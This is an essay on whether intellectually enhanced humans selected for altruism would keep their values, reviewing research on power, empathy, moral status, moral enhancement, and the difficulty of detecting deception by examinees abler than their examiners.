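Not everyone reacts this way. A team including the psychologist Nicole Mead told 206 people that they had earned the best score on a leadership test, then made half of them the "boss" of a group task. The researchers had measured testosterone from saliva samples, according to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. Being the boss made people with high testosterone more narcissistic. Mead told PsyPost, in *Testosterone increases narcissism corruption among power study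 suggests*, that it had no such effect on the rest, about 85 per cent of the sample. She added that power does the most harm when it is held by the people who most want it.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by DeCelles and colleagues, is the most relevant study for selected altruists. The researchers surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity, but less in people with a strong one, meaning those for whom being moral is a central part of who they are. If this is right, power frees people to act on what they already care about, and giving it to a carefully chosen altruist might make her behave better.

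This seems to conflict with Bendahan's finding that honest leaders got worse. The two teams measured different traits, and a person can be truthful without thinking of herself as someone who protects others. The length of exposure may also matter, because Bendahan and colleagues exposed people to the same temptation repeatedly, as real power does, whereas a survey measures how someone feels and behaves at one time. DeCelles's trait is closer to the one the panel is selecting for, but the candidate's life will be more like the repeated choices in Bendahan's study. I don't think either result settles the matter, and a panel that relied on DeCelles alone would have evidence from only one survey and one experiment.

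Being chosen for her goodness might also make the candidate less careful. Ebersole and colleagues repeated an experiment on "moral credentials" with 3,134 people. Those who first had an easy chance to reject sexist statements were afterwards more inclined to say that a job suited a man, though the effect accounted for only about half of one per cent of the variation in answers. But an expert panel's certificate of altruism is a much bigger credential than answers to a questionnaire, and its holder might examine her own motives less often.

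In these experiments, power lasts an hour or so and involves small sums, and everyone knows it will end. An enhanced person's power could last for decades, among people who depend on her and prefer not to tell her when she is wrong. That could make the effect much larger. The effect could also be smaller, because a person with real responsibilities sees what her decisions do to others. Observing actual leaders doesn't settle the question, since people who enjoy power are more likely to seek it.

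### Nobody to argue with

An enhanced person would have very few intellectual equals. Suppose a candidate with an IQ of 145 finds it hard to discuss her work with anyone more than 30 points below her. Before enhancement, about one person in six scores high enough. If enhancement raises her IQ to 195 and the normal curve holds that far, only about one in 136,000 does, or seven people in a city of a million. The 30-point limit is arbitrary, but any similar limit gives a comparably steep drop.

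*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* warns that a lone enhanced person might go "in some weird direction" because of "social starvation", and suggests enhancing people in groups. Benson-Tilsen lists several ways this could happen in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he does not fully endorse these worries. Society might fail to offer very able people empathy, peers or a suitable place in life, and it would also be worse at noticing when they were mistaken or lying.

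He also worries that they would become overconfident because they were the smartest people around. A person can easily mistake being cleverer than everyone else for being clever enough to handle the problem in front of her. Suppose her colleagues object to 200 of her decisions in a year, and she is right about 190 of them. She will reasonably learn that objections are usually a waste of time. But the other ten decisions were mistakes that somebody had warned her about, and if one of them concerns a dangerous technology, her good record on the rest does not reduce the harm. Benson-Tilsen is particularly concerned that they would be overconfident about when it is acceptable to break norms.

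People who seek enhancement may already be more willing to break norms. Benson-Tilsen worries that those who choose it, whether for themselves or for their children, might tend to be the ones who ignore good reasons for caution. A panel could turn away reckless volunteers, but it can only choose among people who are willing, and some of the humblest and most careful candidates may refuse.

No panel can fully control how other people treat her. Benson-Tilsen writes that if enhancement is controversial, enhanced people may face persecution and become antisocial, nihilistic, selfish or reckless in response. After giving up her privacy and risking her health to help strangers, she might receive death threats from some of them. She could reasonably feel less warmly towards them, without any fault in the procedure or her original character. She might also conclude that the world is run so badly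 that somebody urgently needs to take charge of it.

Enhanced companions would relieve her loneliness, but Benson-Tilsen points out that a close-knit early group might express the same views, share the same mistakes and check one another's flaws less. The public might then trust them too much because they all agreed.

### Choices no one has faced

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that human values may be reliable only in conditions like those in which they formed. A program trained to recognise animals in daylight photographs may fail badly on photographs taken at night, even though the program hasn't changed. Similarly, a person's values might lead to sensible judgements in ordinary life but erratic ones in a situation unlike any that she or her ancestors had known. Carlsmith's argument about extreme power concerned two people whose values diverge in unusual cases, whereas Dai's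 concerns one person whose values might not lead to trustworthy judgements at all in such cases.

The woman who ran the clinics has always wanted to save lives and always asked patients before treating them. These commitments rarely clashed, because she could ask each patient. After enhancement, she discovers a harmless compound that would prevent half the world's murders if she put it in the water supply. She can't ask eight billion people, and many would refuse. Her years in the clinics didn't teach her how to weigh consent against that many deaths.

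If she decided to go ahead, the panel would count it as a failure, because its list forbids drugging people without lawful authority. But it might be unable to say that her values had changed, because it would have no earlier refusal to compare her decision with. The panel could ask her about hypothetical cases beforehand, but some real cases will depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) adds that new experiences would reshape the values themselves. Much longer lives, for example, might change how people think about age and death. Blackford sees this as some reason to proceed incrementally.

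People have coped with new moral questions before, though usually slowly and together. When surgeons began transplanting hearts in the 1960s, doctors, lawyers and the public needed years of argument to settle when a donor counts as dead. An enhanced person might face a question that large every few months and have nobody who could argue it through with her at her own speed. Dai's argument therefore suggests that a good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how her values would hold up in new ones, though it does not show that they must fail. It is also a reason to favour firm prohibitions, which at least apply in the same way to strange cases as to ordinary ones.

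### Whether ordinary people would still count

An enhanced person could remain kind and still decide that ordinary people matter less than she does. Philosophers discuss this in terms of moral status, meaning how much a being's interests count and what others may do to it. Most people think a stone has none, a mouse has some and a person has more. Agar has argued that assuming the scale stops with us would be arbitrary. If radical enhancement produced beings with a higher status, it might become permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for them in an emergency, much as scientists now sacrifice mice to develop medicines.

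Agar's distinction makes this concern less pressing for the smaller gains. Blackford reports that Agar accepts enhancement to levels "within or close to what is currently possible" for human beings and objects only to going far beyond them. Agar might therefore accept an IQ of 195, which perhaps one living person has.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that moral status depends on meeting a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons, and be answerable to others for what she does, has full status, and doing these things better doesn't give her more. Voting is similar, since a citizen of sixty has one vote, just like a citizen of twenty. The weakness in this argument is that somebody has to choose the threshold. Humans have chosen one that includes humans and excludes mice, and an enhanced person could suspect us of bias and propose a higher one.

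Thomas Douglas doubts that Buchanan's reply succeeds. He argues instead that even if ordinary people lost some protection against harm, the new beings would have a great deal, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. His argument may answer an objection to creating such beings, but it would hardly reassure the people who had lost protection, and a panel acting for them could not accept it.

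What she comes to believe about moral status matters more to the panel than which philosopher is right, and history gives some reason to worry about what she will believe. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of them because officials considered them mentally deficient. The gap in measured intelligence between the officials and their victims was often no larger than the 50 points at issue here. Most people now regard those programmes as a disgrace, so such a gap doesn't force anyone into contempt. But people of ordinary intelligence came to hold others in contempt without any enhancement, and many of them thought they were doing good.

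Someone enhanced as an adult remembers being ordinary, a protection that a person changed before birth would lack. To believe that ordinary people have a lower status, she would have to believe it of her younger self and of the parents and friends she loved then. She might still come to believe it, as people who have escaped poverty sometimes look down on the poor.

### Caring about people who cannot keep up

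One reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* raised the problem of caring about people who can't be intellectual partners, and looked for commitments that survive a great deal of change. The reader suggested lasting love, religious faith that persists through years of hard thinking, and states that stay democratic. None is a close match. Believers usually have a congregation, and voters can remove their leaders, so a democracy doesn't depend on how its leaders feel.

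A more hopeful comparison is family life, where people love babies, and many look after parents with dementia for years, without expecting much conversation. The clinic founder never needed her patients as intellectual partners either, so losing that possibility would not weaken her original reasons for helping them.

She could lose the habit of listening to farmers. In the early years, they told her that the clinic's opening hours were useless during harvest, so she changed the hours. After enhancement, she can usually predict what a farmer will say, and waiting for him to finish begins to feel unnecessary. If she stops asking, she may still care about farmers for the rest of her life, but only as she imagines them, and nobody will be in a position to correct her when she is wrong about them.

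## Choosing people who care about humanity

The panel should start with people who care a great deal about humanity, since power, isolation and unfamiliar decisions could all weaken that concern. Intelligence barely predicts how much someone cares, and many people would look for empathy first instead.

### Is empathy the right trait?

Suppose a frightened man arrives at the clinic with chest pains. If the founder has a lot of affective empathy, she feels some of his fear. If she has a lot of cognitive empathy, she can tell that he is more afraid of leaving his children without money than of dying. Concern for humanity, which led her to build a clinic for people she had never met, is different from both. A good con artist needs cognitive empathy, and someone who feels other people's distress strongly may leave the room to escape it.

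An empathy questionnaire is cheap but gives a panel little information. Murphy and Lilienfeld's *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies, with 14,327 participants, that compared people's ratings of their own empathy with their performance on tests of reading thoughts and feelings. Self-rated cognitive empathy explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in performance, a correlation of about 0.1. The later study *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* found no link between self-ratings and performance for cognitive empathy (−0.06) but a moderate one for affective empathy (0.31), perhaps because people are better at judging how much they feel than how accurately they read others.

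If a panel replaced the questionnaire with a test of recognizing emotions and picked the highest scorers, it would partly be selecting for intelligence again. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* reports that skill at naming the emotions in real facial expressions correlated at 0.37 with general cognitive ability, and cites an earlier meta-analysis that found 0.19 for tests of this kind. After enhancement, a candidate's score might also rise without her caring any more than before.

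Empathy is also a weak guide to who will hurt people. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon and colleagues, 2014) combined 106 results from adults, including students and criminals, and found a correlation of only −0.11. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. *The relation between empathy and offending* (van Langen, Wissink and colleagues) covered 38 studies and found a stronger link for cognitive empathy, on which offenders scored 0.43 SD lower than other people, but they scored only 0.19 SD lower on affective empathy. Vachon's team warns that the field relies on a few questionnaires, so bad measurement may explain part of the weak result. Even if it does, a panel that has only those questionnaires would still struggle to predict aggression from them.

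The psychologist Paul Bloom's objection to relying on empathy would hold even if the questionnaires were perfect. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it draws our attention to one child in a well but not to thousands of children we can't see, and because it falls most easily on people who resemble us. Bloom would rather rely on careful reasoning about how to help and on compassion, a wish for others to do well that doesn't require sharing their pain. PsyPost's *Exploring the connection between empathy, neurohormones and aggression* (2014) describes how empathy can even lead to violence, since people who feel for a victim may attack whoever seems to threaten the victim. Bloom's point about numbers matters particularly for an enhanced person, whose decisions could affect millions of people she will never meet.

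One reply is that feeling for people may stop a well-meaning person from harming a few of them to help the rest. The brain-damaged patients Koenigs and colleagues studied had lost much of their empathy, and they were more willing to approve of such sacrifices. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) found that, among people without such injuries, those with more empathic concern were less willing to accept harming innocent people for a greater good. Bloom could answer that empathic concern, which means warmth towards people in trouble, is closer to what he calls compassion than to shared pain. On this evidence, the panel should worry about a candidate who feels nothing for others, but not give extra credit to one who readily shares their pain.

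### Measures closer to concern for humanity

During the Second World War, officials ordered the French pastor André Trocmé to hand over the names of the Jews he was sheltering. He replied that he and his wife did not know what a Jew was, and added, "We only know people." According to *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, studies of people who rescued Jews suggest that the trait they most shared was a sense of belonging to one human family.

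In 2012 the psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues published a questionnaire that measures how much people care about humanity as a whole. People answer nine questions, such as how much love and concern they feel for a group, about each of three groups: their community, their country and all humans everywhere. The answers about all humans make up the score. *In search of the super-humane (those who identify with all of humanity)* (Jarrett, 2012) summarises ten studies of the questionnaire. Scores were stable over ten weeks, and members of Human Rights Watch scored particularly high. High scorers in the United States valued American and Afghan lives more equally and were more willing to give to international charities.

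The scale combines two attitudes that enhancement might affect differently. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* notes that researchers have repeatedly found two groups of questions in it. One group is about a bond with humanity, such as how often you say "we" about people all over the world. The other is about concern, such as how much you want to help them when they are in need. An enhanced person might reasonably stop saying "we" about people who think so differently from her. The panel should therefore give more weight to the questions about concern, which don't depend on her feeling like one of them.

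It is less clear how well the scale predicts actual helping. In *Situational assessment of empathy and compassion*, scores on the part about all humans correlated with the help that 78 people reported giving in real life at 0.24 or 0.33, depending on how the researchers scored the help. The correlation between that part and another of the study's measures of helpful behaviour was 0.01.

Kahane and colleagues wanted to measure how far ordinary people think like utilitarians. They wrote 94 statements, asked 11 philosophers to criticise them, and tested the remaining 77 on 960 people online. Two patterns in the answers became the final scale. One is impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, however distant they are. People who score high on it agree, for example, that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when an effective charity could use it. The other is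 instrumental harm, the view that it can be right to hurt an innocent person as a means of helping several others.

A panel wants a candidate who scores high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm. Such people are not hard to find, because the two scores were independent among ordinary people. People who identified with all humanity tended to score higher on impartial beneficence (a correlation of 0.33) and lower on instrumental harm (−0.19). Among moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely linked. Perhaps people who already accept both views are more likely to become philosophers or to stay in the profession. But years of trying to make their moral views consistent might also push people who believe in impartial beneficence towards accepting instrumental harm, and an enhanced person would probably do a lot of that kind of thinking. The panel should therefore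 ask a candidate why she rejects instrumental harm. Her answer is safer if she has already defended it against good objections.

### People who have already made sacrifices

Questionnaires record what people say about themselves, and *A revised instrument for the assessment of empathy and Theory of Mind* cites research in which self-reported altruism was unrelated to altruistic behaviour. Some researchers avoid this problem by finding people who have made a rare sacrifice for others, then looking for what sets those people apart.

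Donating a kidney to a stranger is the best-known example. Marsh and colleagues (2014), in *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists*, scanned donors' brains and found differences opposite to those earlier studies had found in psychopaths. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* says that the right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to fearful faces in 19 donors than in 20 other people. This small study supports a difference between the groups' averages, but a panel could not use it to accept or reject an individual.

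*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of altruists. It compares 207 ordinary adults with 347 people who had donated a kidney, bone marrow or part of their liver, risked their lives in a rescue, or worked for a humanitarian organisation such as Doctors Without Borders. Self-rated empathy and agreeableness did not distinguish the altruists well from the other adults. The altruists scored higher on honesty-humility, an unwillingness to gain at other people's expense, and lower on personal distress, the tendency to be overwhelmed by one's own feelings in an emergency.

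Most of the groups also differed in how sharply their generosity fell as the other person became more distant. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose how much money to give up for people at various places on it. Their choices fit the formula

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where v is the amount someone would give up for person N on the list, V₀ is the amount before any reduction for distance, and k measures how quickly generosity fades. If V₀ is $80 and k is 0.05, she gives up about $13 for person 100. If k is 0.01, she gives up $40. The altruists tended to have a lower k. But person 100 is still someone they would recognise, perhaps a neighbour whose name they don't know, so the task stops well short of humanity.

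Rhoads and colleagues then tried to identify altruists from their scores alone. Given a random altruist and a random ordinary adult, their statistical model would pick the altruist about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They checked this on only about 55 people. They also tested the altruists after their sacrifices, and donating a kidney might change how people see themselves. Rhoads and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the altruists do not describe themselves as especially altruistic and say in interviews that anyone would have done the same. Because of this modesty, a selection panel that interviewed such people might find them unimpressive.

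The panel's intuitions could mislead it too. Two representative samples of Americans expected these altruists to be better than average on nearly every trait, including being outgoing and hard-working. They were right about only one of the six personality dimensions, honesty-humility. The second sample was right about five of the six for former Miss America contestants.

Even people who have made a genuine sacrifice for others may be willing to harm some people to benefit more, which is what the panel fears most. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) used Kahane's questionnaire to compare 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 58 who hadn't. Each extra point on impartial beneficence was associated with 65 per cent higher odds of being a donor. Scores on instrumental harm made no detectable difference, although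 the researchers had predicted that donors would score lower. The donors did not seem any more reluctant than other people to harm someone for the greater good.

There are also too few donors. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who choose to become vegetarian, cites an estimate of about 4,000 kidney donations to strangers in the United States between 2001 and 2022. If IQ is distributed among donors as it is in the general population, only about five of them have an IQ above 145. According to the same study, altruists' motives range from religious faith to explicit utilitarianism, so the panel would still have to ask those five why they donated.

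### Friends, employees and old promises

People who know a candidate well have seen her when nobody was assessing her. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recommends interviewing them, and McFarland's research gives this some support. Jarrett reports that close friends and relatives had a good idea of how a person would score on the humanity scale. But they may simply have heard the person's opinions often, and a candidate's friend might want her to be chosen. The panel should pick some of the witnesses itself, including people who once depended on her, such as former employees. It should ask them to describe incidents rather than her character, because the public's idea of an altruist is so inaccurate.

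The reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who wanted a record of keeping promises when it was hard also valued honesty, and gave most weight to promises kept without expecting a reward. Suppose the clinic founder once promised a remote village that its clinic would stay open for ten years. Two years later, a university offered her a laboratory of her own if she closed the clinic and moved to the capital. The villagers had no influence, and nobody else knew about the promise. If she stayed, that is better evidence than a public pledge she kept with journalists watching, or anything she did after the panel announced what it was looking for. It also bears on whether, after enhancement, she would keep the commitments she needs to keep to people who can't hold her to them.

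Such evidence is hard to collect because a promise that nobody knew about has few witnesses. The panel would have to visit the village and also look for promises she broke, which neither she nor her friends are likely to mention. Nobody has measured how well a record of this kind predicts behaviour decades later.

### How much selection can achieve

The value of any of these measures depends on its validity, the correlation between the test score and the trait the test is meant to measure. Suppose the panel tests a large group of brilliant volunteers who are, on average, as kind as everyone else, and takes the top 1 per cent of scorers. If scores and kindness both follow the normal curve, the panel can work out what it will get:

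1. The top 1 per cent all score at least 2.33 SD above the mean. Their average score is the height of the normal curve at that point divided by the share selected, 0.0267 ÷ 0.01, or 2.67 SD.
2. Their average kindness is the validity times their average score. A validity of 0.3 gives 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 SD above the population mean, and a validity of 0.6 gives 1.60 SD.
3. People with the same score still differ in kindness, with an SD of √(1 − validity²). This is 0.95 for the weaker test and 0.80 for the stronger one.
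4. With the weaker test, a person of average kindness is 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84 SD below the selected group's mean, and about 20 per cent of the group fall below that point. With the stronger test the gap is 1.60 ÷ 0.80 = 2 SD, which gives 2.3 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent after allowing for people who only just passed.

| Validity | Average kindness of those selected | Less kind than the average person | More than 2 SD above the average |
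|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.27 SD | about 2 in 5 | about 1 in 25 |
| 0.3 | +0.80 SD | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 10 |
| 0.6 | +1.60 SD | about 1 in 40 | about 3 in 10 |

A validity of 0.3 is close to the stronger of the two correlations between the humanity scale and reported helping. If the panel used such a test to choose the ten highest scorers out of a thousand people, about two of the ten would be less kind than the average person. With a validity of 0.6, the chance that at least one of the ten was below average would still be more than one in five.

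Stricter selection helps less than one might expect. If the panel took only the top scorer in every thousand on a test with a validity of 0.3, about one in seven of the people it chose would still be less kind than average.

A better approach is to combine measures with different sources of error. Six measures, each with a validity of 0.3 and independent errors, have a combined validity of about 0.61. If all six are questionnaires filled in by the same person, their errors will overlap because she flatters or misjudges herself in the same way each time. If the scores correlate at 0.5 with one another, the combined validity is only 0.39. This is a good reason to mix a questionnaire with money choices, the accounts of former employees and a record of promises, even if each is weak on its own.

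These calculations also overstate what the panel knows. Nobody knows the tests' true validity, because there is no perfect measure of concern for humanity to compare them with. Researchers can only compare one imperfect measure with another, such as a questionnaire with reported helping. The calculations also cover only kindness on the day of the test, before enhancement has changed anything.

### What else selection would bring

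Yudkowsky supports enhancement, but in 2023 he warned about trying to breed people to be nicer. He said that anyone who encouraged particular couples to have children for this purpose would soon find that other traits came along with niceness. Cows bred for high milk yields, for example, tended to become less fertile. He also thought that people nicer than anyone has ever been would be outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle, and that strange things would happen to them.

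His first point also applies to choosing among living adults. When the panel selects the top 1 per cent on a test, the selected group's average on every trait that correlates with the score shifts by the correlation times 2.67 SD. If scores on a kindness test had a correlation of 0.3 with kindness and also 0.3 with a wish to be admired, the selected people would average 0.8 SD above the mean on both, so the panel would have selected for the wish to be admired as strongly as for kindness.

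Studies have already linked concern for others to traits the panel may not want. People who identify with all humanity also tend to be more neurotic, which baffled McFarland and his colleagues. A person who worries a lot about everyone might not cope well with power over them. In an exploratory analysis, Amormino and colleagues found that kidney donors cared less about security than other people did. That may help someone agree to an experimental enhancement, or to surgery for a stranger's sake, but it is less welcome in someone who will make decisions about dangerous technology. The panel could measure such traits and reject people with worrying combinations, but each extra requirement leaves fewer candidates.

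Yudkowsky's second point hardly applies to adults chosen as they are. However kind the clinic founder is, the panel can see how her kindness has worked out in her marriage, friendships and job. The point applies much more to germline engineering. If scientists chose gene variants for both intelligence and kindness, they might produce children kinder than anyone who has ever lived, and nobody could predict whether such a child could refuse an unreasonable request.

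### Making people kinder directly

Scientists could try to change people's motives, which philosophers call moral enhancement, rather than search for exceptionally kind people. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a well-known case for it in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. According to the summary in *Moral Enhancement*, they argue that technology keeps increasing the harm one person can do, until one individual might be able to destroy humanity. Yet people cooperate poorly in very large groups and across national or ethnic lines. Making people more intelligent without making them morally better would increase the danger by speeding up the discovery of new ways to do harm. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity has a duty to improve its moral dispositions.

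For the panel, this suggests treating the candidate's motives as well as her intelligence. There is some evidence that drugs can affect moral behaviour. *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions* (Fabiano, 2020) reviews experiments in which raising people's serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, made them more likely to cooperate in a repeated game and to stick to moral rules in dilemmas. Lowering it made them more likely to take too much from a shared resource. Fabiano calls these findings tentative, and they are a long way from a treatment that would make someone care about strangers for the rest of her life.

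Many critics say that problems such as climate change are political, and that making individuals kinder would do little to solve them. Others worry that a gentler population would be easier to dominate. Both objections are weaker when the plan is to treat a few people who will have unusual power. Fabiano's own objections are harder to dismiss, because they concern what happens inside the person treated.

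He points out that kindness towards one's own group often goes with hostility to outsiders. The hormone oxytocin, which some researchers have suggested as a moral enhancer, seems to make people more generous but also makes them favour their own group. Trying to remove that favouritism could also backfire, because people who ignore group membership are mostly individualists who care about their own gains. A treatment that made the clinic founder more loyal to her fellow enhanced people would be worse than no treatment.

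Fabiano also expects changes of this kind to reinforce themselves. He imagines Steve, who thinks all violence is wrong and takes a pill to become less aggressive. The pill makes him condemn violence even more, so he takes another. Eventually he is willing to give up everything else for peace, and he decides that no number of happy lives can make up for the violence on Earth. He now welcomes human extinction, and the original Steve would never have taken a pill that had that effect. In another version, Steve stops after one pill but no longer feels outraged by world poverty. He ought to reverse the treatment, but he refuses because outrage now seems to him too much like violence.

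Thomas Douglas has questioned arguments like this one, saying that if people who have tried a mild change want a stronger one, their experience may be evidence that the stronger one is good. Fabiano answers that this holds only if the mild change has left their judgement intact, and a pill that alters what Steve values also alters how he judges the next pill. Fabiano's answer is more convincing, for the reason Pettigrew gave for distrusting approval after the fact.

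Buchanan is more optimistic about changing human beings. He argues that evolution has made organisms robust, with spare systems that can take over from damaged ones, parts that can change without affecting the rest, and development that comes out much the same despite small genetic differences. Fabiano replies that evolution protected us against dangers that kept recurring, and technological changes to our motives were never among them. He adds that moral traits depend on many connected brain systems, so changing one is likely to affect the others. The dopamine drugs that turned some Parkinson's patients into gamblers give his reply some support.

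A computer simulation in *Moral Enhancement* gives another reason for caution. In it, 100 simple simulated people played games with one another and could change how much they cared about their own and others' gains. Each tended to copy those who seemed most satisfied. Starting from random preferences, the population settled into one of two states. In the first, people wanted good results for themselves and others. In the second, everybody wanted bad results for everyone, got them, and was nearly as satisfied as possible. Only the first state remained stable when the researchers kept replacing the 5 per cent who were objectively worst off with typical humans. Real people are far more complicated, but the model illustrates why a treated person's satisfaction with her new motives would be poor evidence that they were good.

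Moral enhancement has another drawback when the panel has already selected a candidate. Her twenty years in the clinics and the promise she kept to the village are evidence about the motives she had at the time. If a drug replaces those motives, even with ones that look better, the panel can no longer learn much about her from her record. Fabiano objects only to deep changes in broad traits such as empathy or aggression. He doesn't oppose narrower changes, such as using a drug to stop a judge's racial bias from affecting certain cases. A similarly narrow treatment might help the founder stay patient while a farmer finishes his sentence, and leave most of her record useful as evidence. But Fabiano warns that it would not be easy to keep even a narrow change from spreading to other traits.

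## Testing people who may understand the test better than the examiners

The panel has to examine the candidate again once enhancement has begun, however well it chose her, and by then she may understand its tests better than the people who wrote them. If the clinic founder returns with 50 more IQ points and gives the same answers about farmers, strangers and consent as before, she may still mean them, or she may have stopped caring about farmers and know which answers the panel hopes to hear.

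Nobody can get a high score on a mathematics test just by wanting one. *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2009) explains why with a model of faking by job applicants. People fake a test when they are willing and able to and have the opportunity, and they usually don't if any of these is entirely absent. A mathematics test gives them no opportunity, but a question about how much they care for strangers does, because the examiners can't look up the answer.

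A person whose values had drifted harmfully would be willing to deceive her examiners, since an honest answer could end her enhancement and perhaps her freedom. She would also be able to, because enhancement is supposed to improve the kind of thinking needed to work out what a question measures. Examiners normally understand this better than the person they are testing, but in her case they may not.

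A candidate whose values haven't changed also has a strong reason to pass, because she wants to get on with her work. She might polish her answers out of nervousness, so the panel can't treat a suspiciously perfect interview as proof of drift.

### How well people detect lies

People detect lies only slightly better than chance, though experienced interviewers often believe they can tell when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Speakers also looked more deceptive when they had a special reason to want to be believed. Bond and DePaulo expect this to happen to truthful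 people too, so an honest candidate with years of work at stake might look dishonest.

In these experiments, the typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and the people judging it had never met the speaker. A panel would have months and a thick file, so it could probably do better than 54 per cent, but mostly by checking facts. Practice at watching people does not seem to help. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found no significant relationship between accuracy and age, education, experience or confidence. Detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than other people.

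The panel also could not simply hire a gifted examiner. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual judges. The best scored about 75 per cent, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have scored. Hearing from the founder's friends that she has always been a hopeless liar would not help much either. *Disentangling Person and Message Effects on Variation in Lie-Detection Judgments* covers more than 45,000 judgements of people who each made several statements. Some statements were easier to see through than others, but the speakers did not differ in how transparent they were.

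### When the liar is abler than the judge

Most of the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review were college students, and nobody seems to have tested judges against speakers 50 IQ points above them. Such a gap might make lies harder to detect. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that society would be worse at noticing when enhanced people lied because they would be so unlike everyone else. The difference could come from who volunteers, what the method does to them, or their intelligence itself. This is plausible, because people have learned what they know about liars mainly from liars of roughly ordinary ability.

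*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses of how people judge honesty, reports that observers strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). An enhanced person would rarely seem incompetent, so observers might believe her more readily than an honest person who stumbles over his words.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the opposing view in *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They see a large "comprehensibility gap" between people and AI, but think one is unlikely between ordinary people and modestly smarter ones. This is a fair point about motives, because the panel knows what pride, loneliness and resentment do to people and can ask about them. It might not know what to ask a mind with no human emotions.

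But an examiner can understand what motivates a person without knowing whether she is telling the truth. The students in the lie-detection experiments had the same kind of brain and emotions as the speakers, yet still did little better than chance.

### What job applicants do

Employers have long given personality tests to people with a strong reason to pass. *Do applicants fake?* reports that 30 to 50 per cent of applicants raised their scores when a job depended on the result. The percentage varied with how strictly the researchers defined a rise. The higher scores changed the applicants' ranking enough to affect who would be hired.

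Levashina and her colleagues studied whether more able people fake more. Their sample was 17,368 applicants for professional jobs in the US government, who answered 88 questions about their past experience and behaviour. The researchers had added three questions about a government form, a budgeting technique and a method of avoiding conflict in teams, none of which existed. Although the employer had warned that it might verify the answers and reject anyone who lied, 24 per cent of applicants claimed to have used at least one of them.

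On average, more able applicants faked less. Verbal ability, on a scale with a mean of 100 and an SD of 10, averaged 101 among applicants who made no false claims and 84 among the few who made all three. But ability seemed to help those who did fake. Job knowledge correlated with the score on the real questions at 0.17 among applicants who made no false claims and at 0.40 among those who made three.

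The first result is less reassuring about candidates whose values have drifted harmfully. Levashina and colleagues suggest that able people fake less because they expect to do well honestly and don't think cheating is worth the risk. A candidate with harmful values could not expect to do well honestly, so she would no longer have that reason to tell the truth, though she would still be able to deceive.

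The method may also have missed some of the most skilled fakers, because an applicant who exaggerated only real experience would have counted as honest. It may have counted some confused applicants as fakers, too. Levashina and colleagues read 50 of the explanations from applicants who claimed to use the fictitious budgeting technique often, and about one in seven of these applicants had indicated that they didn't know what it was. The researchers still think most of the false claims were deliberate.

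### Ten spies among ten thousand

The US government has tried to screen large numbers of employees for disloyalty with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assesses how well this works, drawing on 57 studies that all tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Its committee concluded that, among people untrained in defeating the test, polygraphs could detect lies at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

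Screening is harder than investigating a crime because its questions are vaguer. An investigator can ask "Did you take the file home yesterday?", which has a clear answer, but a screening question like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not have one. An employee who answers it truthfully might still feel that she is lying. Screening job applicants is harder still, because examiners have to infer what someone will do from different things she did before. The panel's question, whether a candidate would ever sacrifice strangers, is at least as vague as any of these.

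The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research on polygraphs supports. The examiners can make it sensitive, so that it catches most spies, or strict, so that it accuses few loyal people:

| Result | Spies, sensitive test | Loyal employees, sensitive test | Spies, strict test | Loyal employees, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
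| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

Only about one in 200 of the people who fail the sensitive test is a spy. The strict test gives the right result for more than 99.5 per cent of employees, but eight of the ten spies pass it. High overall accuracy can therefore be almost worthless when the people sought are rare.

Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. The National Research Council noted that no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. There is also none for concern for humanity. The Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. A panel could likewise relax its other precautions after announcing that its candidate had passed.

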